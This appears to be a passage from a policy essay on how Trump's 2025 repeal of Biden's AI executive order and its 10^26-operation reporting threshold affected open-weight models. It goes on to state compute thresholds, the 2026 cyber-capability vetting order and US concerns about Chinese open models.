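Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded nearly 80 Biden-era orders and memoranda. He offered no replacement that day. Axios reported that agencies had already carried out much of Biden's order. After the repeal, developers of the most advanced models no longer had to share safety test results with the government. The law firm Mintz (2025) called the repeal "to some degree a symbolic first move".

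Three days later Trump signed a second order, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. It required his technology advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or revoke whatever did not serve American dominance in AI. The White House budget office got 60 days to revise its guidance on how agencies use AI. Eric Gastfriend, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told O'Brien and Parvini (2025) of the Associated Press that agencies had already frozen their AI policy projects after the repeal.

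According to ARI's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, finished work mostly survived the repeal, including a federal guide to managing the risks of generative AI. The AI Safety Institute, the government's main body for testing advanced models, also survived because Commerce had created it under older powers. ARI expected the new administration to rename it with more emphasis on innovation, and by July 2025 it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Trump also at first left in place two of Biden's January 2025 orders, one on data centers and one on cybersecurity, as the law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025).

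### The reporting rule that Commerce never finished

Commerce ran a pilot survey of developers in early 2024, and in September it proposed a permanent version of the reporting requirement. Companies would have reported every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. This was also the first time officials used their power to adjust the thresholds. They kept the one for training runs but proposed covering fewer companies by raising the minimum network speed for computing clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

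Biden left office without a final rule, and Trump's general freeze on new regulations paused the draft. ARI thought it was unlikely to survive in its existing form, partly because some Republicans in Congress considered the Defense Production Act the wrong law for collecting this information. The proposal to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models stalled in the same way.

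The repeal therefore removed the instruction behind the reports and the early collection of information, but no permanent rule had taken effect. Anyone who says the repeal lifted a heavy burden from AI developers has to explain what that burden was.

### Whether the order held back open models

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published the study of open-weight models that Biden had ordered. It recommended against restricting the release of model weights for the time being, because it judged that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. It advised the government to monitor the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models and existing technology, and to be ready to act if that risk grew.

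The study is good evidence against the fear that the order was a first step toward banning open models. The order relied on it to develop a policy on open weights, and the study recommended against restricting them. But this was only a recommendation, and a later administration could have drawn a different conclusion from the same evidence.

The compute figures also suggest that the order did little harm. In June 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute developers use, counted 84 large models with downloadable weights and known training compute. Most were trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 operations (Cottier, You and Martemianova, 2024, *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights*). That is 100 to 1,000 times below the order's threshold. The table compares some of the best-known models with that threshold.

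| Model | Released | Weights at release | Training compute | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | Open | 8.4 × 10^23 | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Open | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Closed | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% |

The first three figures come from the usual approximation based on parameters and tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, the calculation uses only the 37 billion parameters active for each token, out of 671 billion. The Grok 3 figure is Epoch AI's estimate in its *Compute-intensive models* table.

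The threshold was closer than it looked in 2023. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with about 45 times as much compute as it had used for Llama 2 a year earlier, and another 2.6-fold increase would have taken it past 10^26. An advocate of open models could reasonably have expected Meta to cross the threshold, and have to start filing reports, within one or two model generations.

DeepSeek built R1, the reasoning model that alarmed American investors and politicians, on top of DeepSeek-V3. It released R1 on the day Trump revoked the order, so the repeal can't have helped DeepSeek build it. American reporting rules also don't explain why a Chinese company was ahead in open models, because an American company could have trained a model of V3's size without reporting it.

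The venture capital firm a16z nevertheless blamed the order, claiming that Biden had tried to hold compute below an arbitrary threshold, keep out open source and let the biggest companies capture regulation. The order did not cap compute or bar open source. The claim about capture is at least arguable as a prediction, but the order had not raised the cost of any known open model before its repeal.

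Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10^26 operations. xAI released it 28 days after the repeal, but the training must have started before the repeal. Epoch AI's estimate assumes a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, which would have needed about 54 days even at their full theoretical speed in the usual 16-bit arithmetic. So the reporting requirement had probably just begun to matter when Trump ended it.

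The threshold would soon have mattered much more. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It is unclear whether any of them has open weights. If the order had survived unchanged, Commerce would have had to raise the threshold or accept reports on models that were no longer unusual. The order was therefore repealed too soon to show much about how a lasting reporting requirement would have affected open models.

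### What Jeffries blamed instead

Jeffries has no known public comment on the repeal. His main statement on open models after the repeal is a newsletter essay, *How to Build an American DeepSeek and Why We Need It Now*. Judging by the products it describes as new, he wrote it around the end of March 2025. He thinks the United States is losing to China in open models and robotics, and he doesn't mention Biden's order or compute thresholds among the causes.

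Jeffries puts most of the blame on a shortage of computing capacity. Chips cost $30,000 to $50,000 each, and AI companies can't get enough of them to serve their customers. Releasing a model openly gets around this, because other people run it on their own machines, and some of them later pay the developer for support or a more powerful version. He also blames companies for keeping their best models to themselves, and a safety culture that he says has "infected" American labs. Among government policies, he blames limits on chip exports and efforts to ban Chinese models.

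This is weak evidence that he thought the order had done no harm, because he was writing two months after the repeal and had little reason to attack a rule that no longer existed. The essay does weaken the claim that regulation was the main obstacle, since most of the obstacles he describes would have existed without the order.

Jeffries is too bleak about American open AI in places. He says Meta's last Llama release was in April 2024, but Meta released Llama 3.1 that July. He calls Meta the only American open source lab, although Google and the nonprofit Ai2 were also publishing model weights. He also declares that "the pre-training scaling laws are dead", because OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used ten times more compute than earlier models and seemed to him hardly better. One disappointing model is weak evidence for such a general claim. If the claim were true, a compute threshold would be a poor guide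 to danger, though he doesn't draw this conclusion.

His remedy could have made an open lab subject to the order's reporting rules. He wants a company to buy huge clusters of chips, reserve half for training, and rent out up to 80% of that half whenever it is idle. A cluster of 100,000 H100s performs almost 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which was the order's threshold for clusters. At the lowest price he gives, the chips alone would cost $3 billion, so the cost of filing reports would have been trivial by comparison.

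### Where compute thresholds survived

The federal threshold disappeared, but California adopted the same number in Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counts the developer's later fine-tuning toward that total, a point Biden's order had left unclear. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and explain how they apply it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

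SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and doesn't make developers hold back a risky model, so it drops the duties that made SB 1047 so threatening to open releases. State officials can recommend a new threshold each year, but the legislature has to enact it, which addresses Jeffries's 2024 complaint that officials could change the threshold themselves.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write Trump's 2025 AI plan, opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53. Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says new reasoning models had impressed Ball. Ball still thinks compute thresholds are the wrong tool and that governments should regulate companies instead of models. SB 53 partly does this, since its revenue test applies to the company.

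New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It also applies to developers of the largest models and gives them 72 hours to report serious safety incidents. The same month, Trump signed an order against what he considered an inconsistent and costly set of state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

The European Union's threshold of 10^25 is a tenth of Biden's. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report incidents. Open models are exempt from some of the EU's other rules for general-purpose AI, but they lose these exemptions if they pose systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model of 2024, was at almost four times the European threshold but well below Biden's, so EU regulation was a more immediate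 problem for it than US regulation.

Outsiders often can't tell which models cross these thresholds. Epoch AI puts Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 1.6 × 10^25 operations, but labels the figure low-precision because it was estimated from the model's benchmark scores. A regulator can check a compute total only if the developer discloses it.

### The 2026 order and its test of cyber capability

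Trump signed a new AI order on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious software vulnerabilities. He had called off a stricter version more than a week earlier, saying it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The signed order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no compute threshold. It instructs agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can find and exploit software flaws, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

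Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that this part does not authorize a mandatory license or approval for developing or publishing a model. A source told Axios that David Sacks, Trump's former White House AI adviser, pushed for that wording.

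The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts this with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach." Biden's order did not require a license either, so the differences are that Trump's is voluntary and that it measures what a model can do. A capability test can identify a small, cheap model that is unusually good at hacking. But because these tests are secret, the public can't judge whether the standard is sensible. A company can also decline to show the government its model.

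The White House's AI vetting plan appears to exempt open models for now. Three people familiar with the plan told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026) that the vetting would focus on top products from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities jumped (*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026).

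The exemption suits open developers, but it is hard to defend as a security measure. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. In October, its *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the case for testing it before release is stronger than for a closed model.

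### Support for open models and worry about Chinese ones

The administration had endorsed open models well before it exempted them. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said the government should create "a supportive environment for open models", while letting developers decide whether to release them. It recommended making it easier for startups and academics to rent computing power without long contracts. It also backed the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program Biden's order had started, and told NTIA to help small businesses adopt open models.

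The AI researcher Nathan Lambert welcomed this in his newsletter Interconnects, in *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*. He noted that the executive branch has limited power to fund such things, and that American companies release few open models largely because doing so has little business value. His explanation overlaps with Jeffries's, and neither the repeal nor a supportive policy document solves the problem of business value.

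Companies have since split over openness roughly along business lines. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed a letter defending open-weight AI in July 2026, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when open models spread. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to closed models. This split fits Jeffries's suspicion about motives, though declining to sign a letter is not the same as lobbying for a ban.

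Jeffries correctly predicted in his 2025 essay that American companies would build on Chinese models if they had no good American ones. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, and the coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot AI's Kimi, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). In October 2026, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI, among others, now offer American open-weight models, so the shortage Jeffries described has eased, but demand for Chinese models continues.

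In July, the White House had not ruled out action on Chinese open models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). By November, officials were considering a rule that would require American companies that use Chinese AI to say so on their websites, to discourage its use without restricting it outright. Unlike the reports required under Biden's order, these disclosures would be public. The rule could also affect small companies that only use an open model, which the 10^26 threshold never did. In late November, it was still unclear whether the proposal had enough support to become a formal rule.
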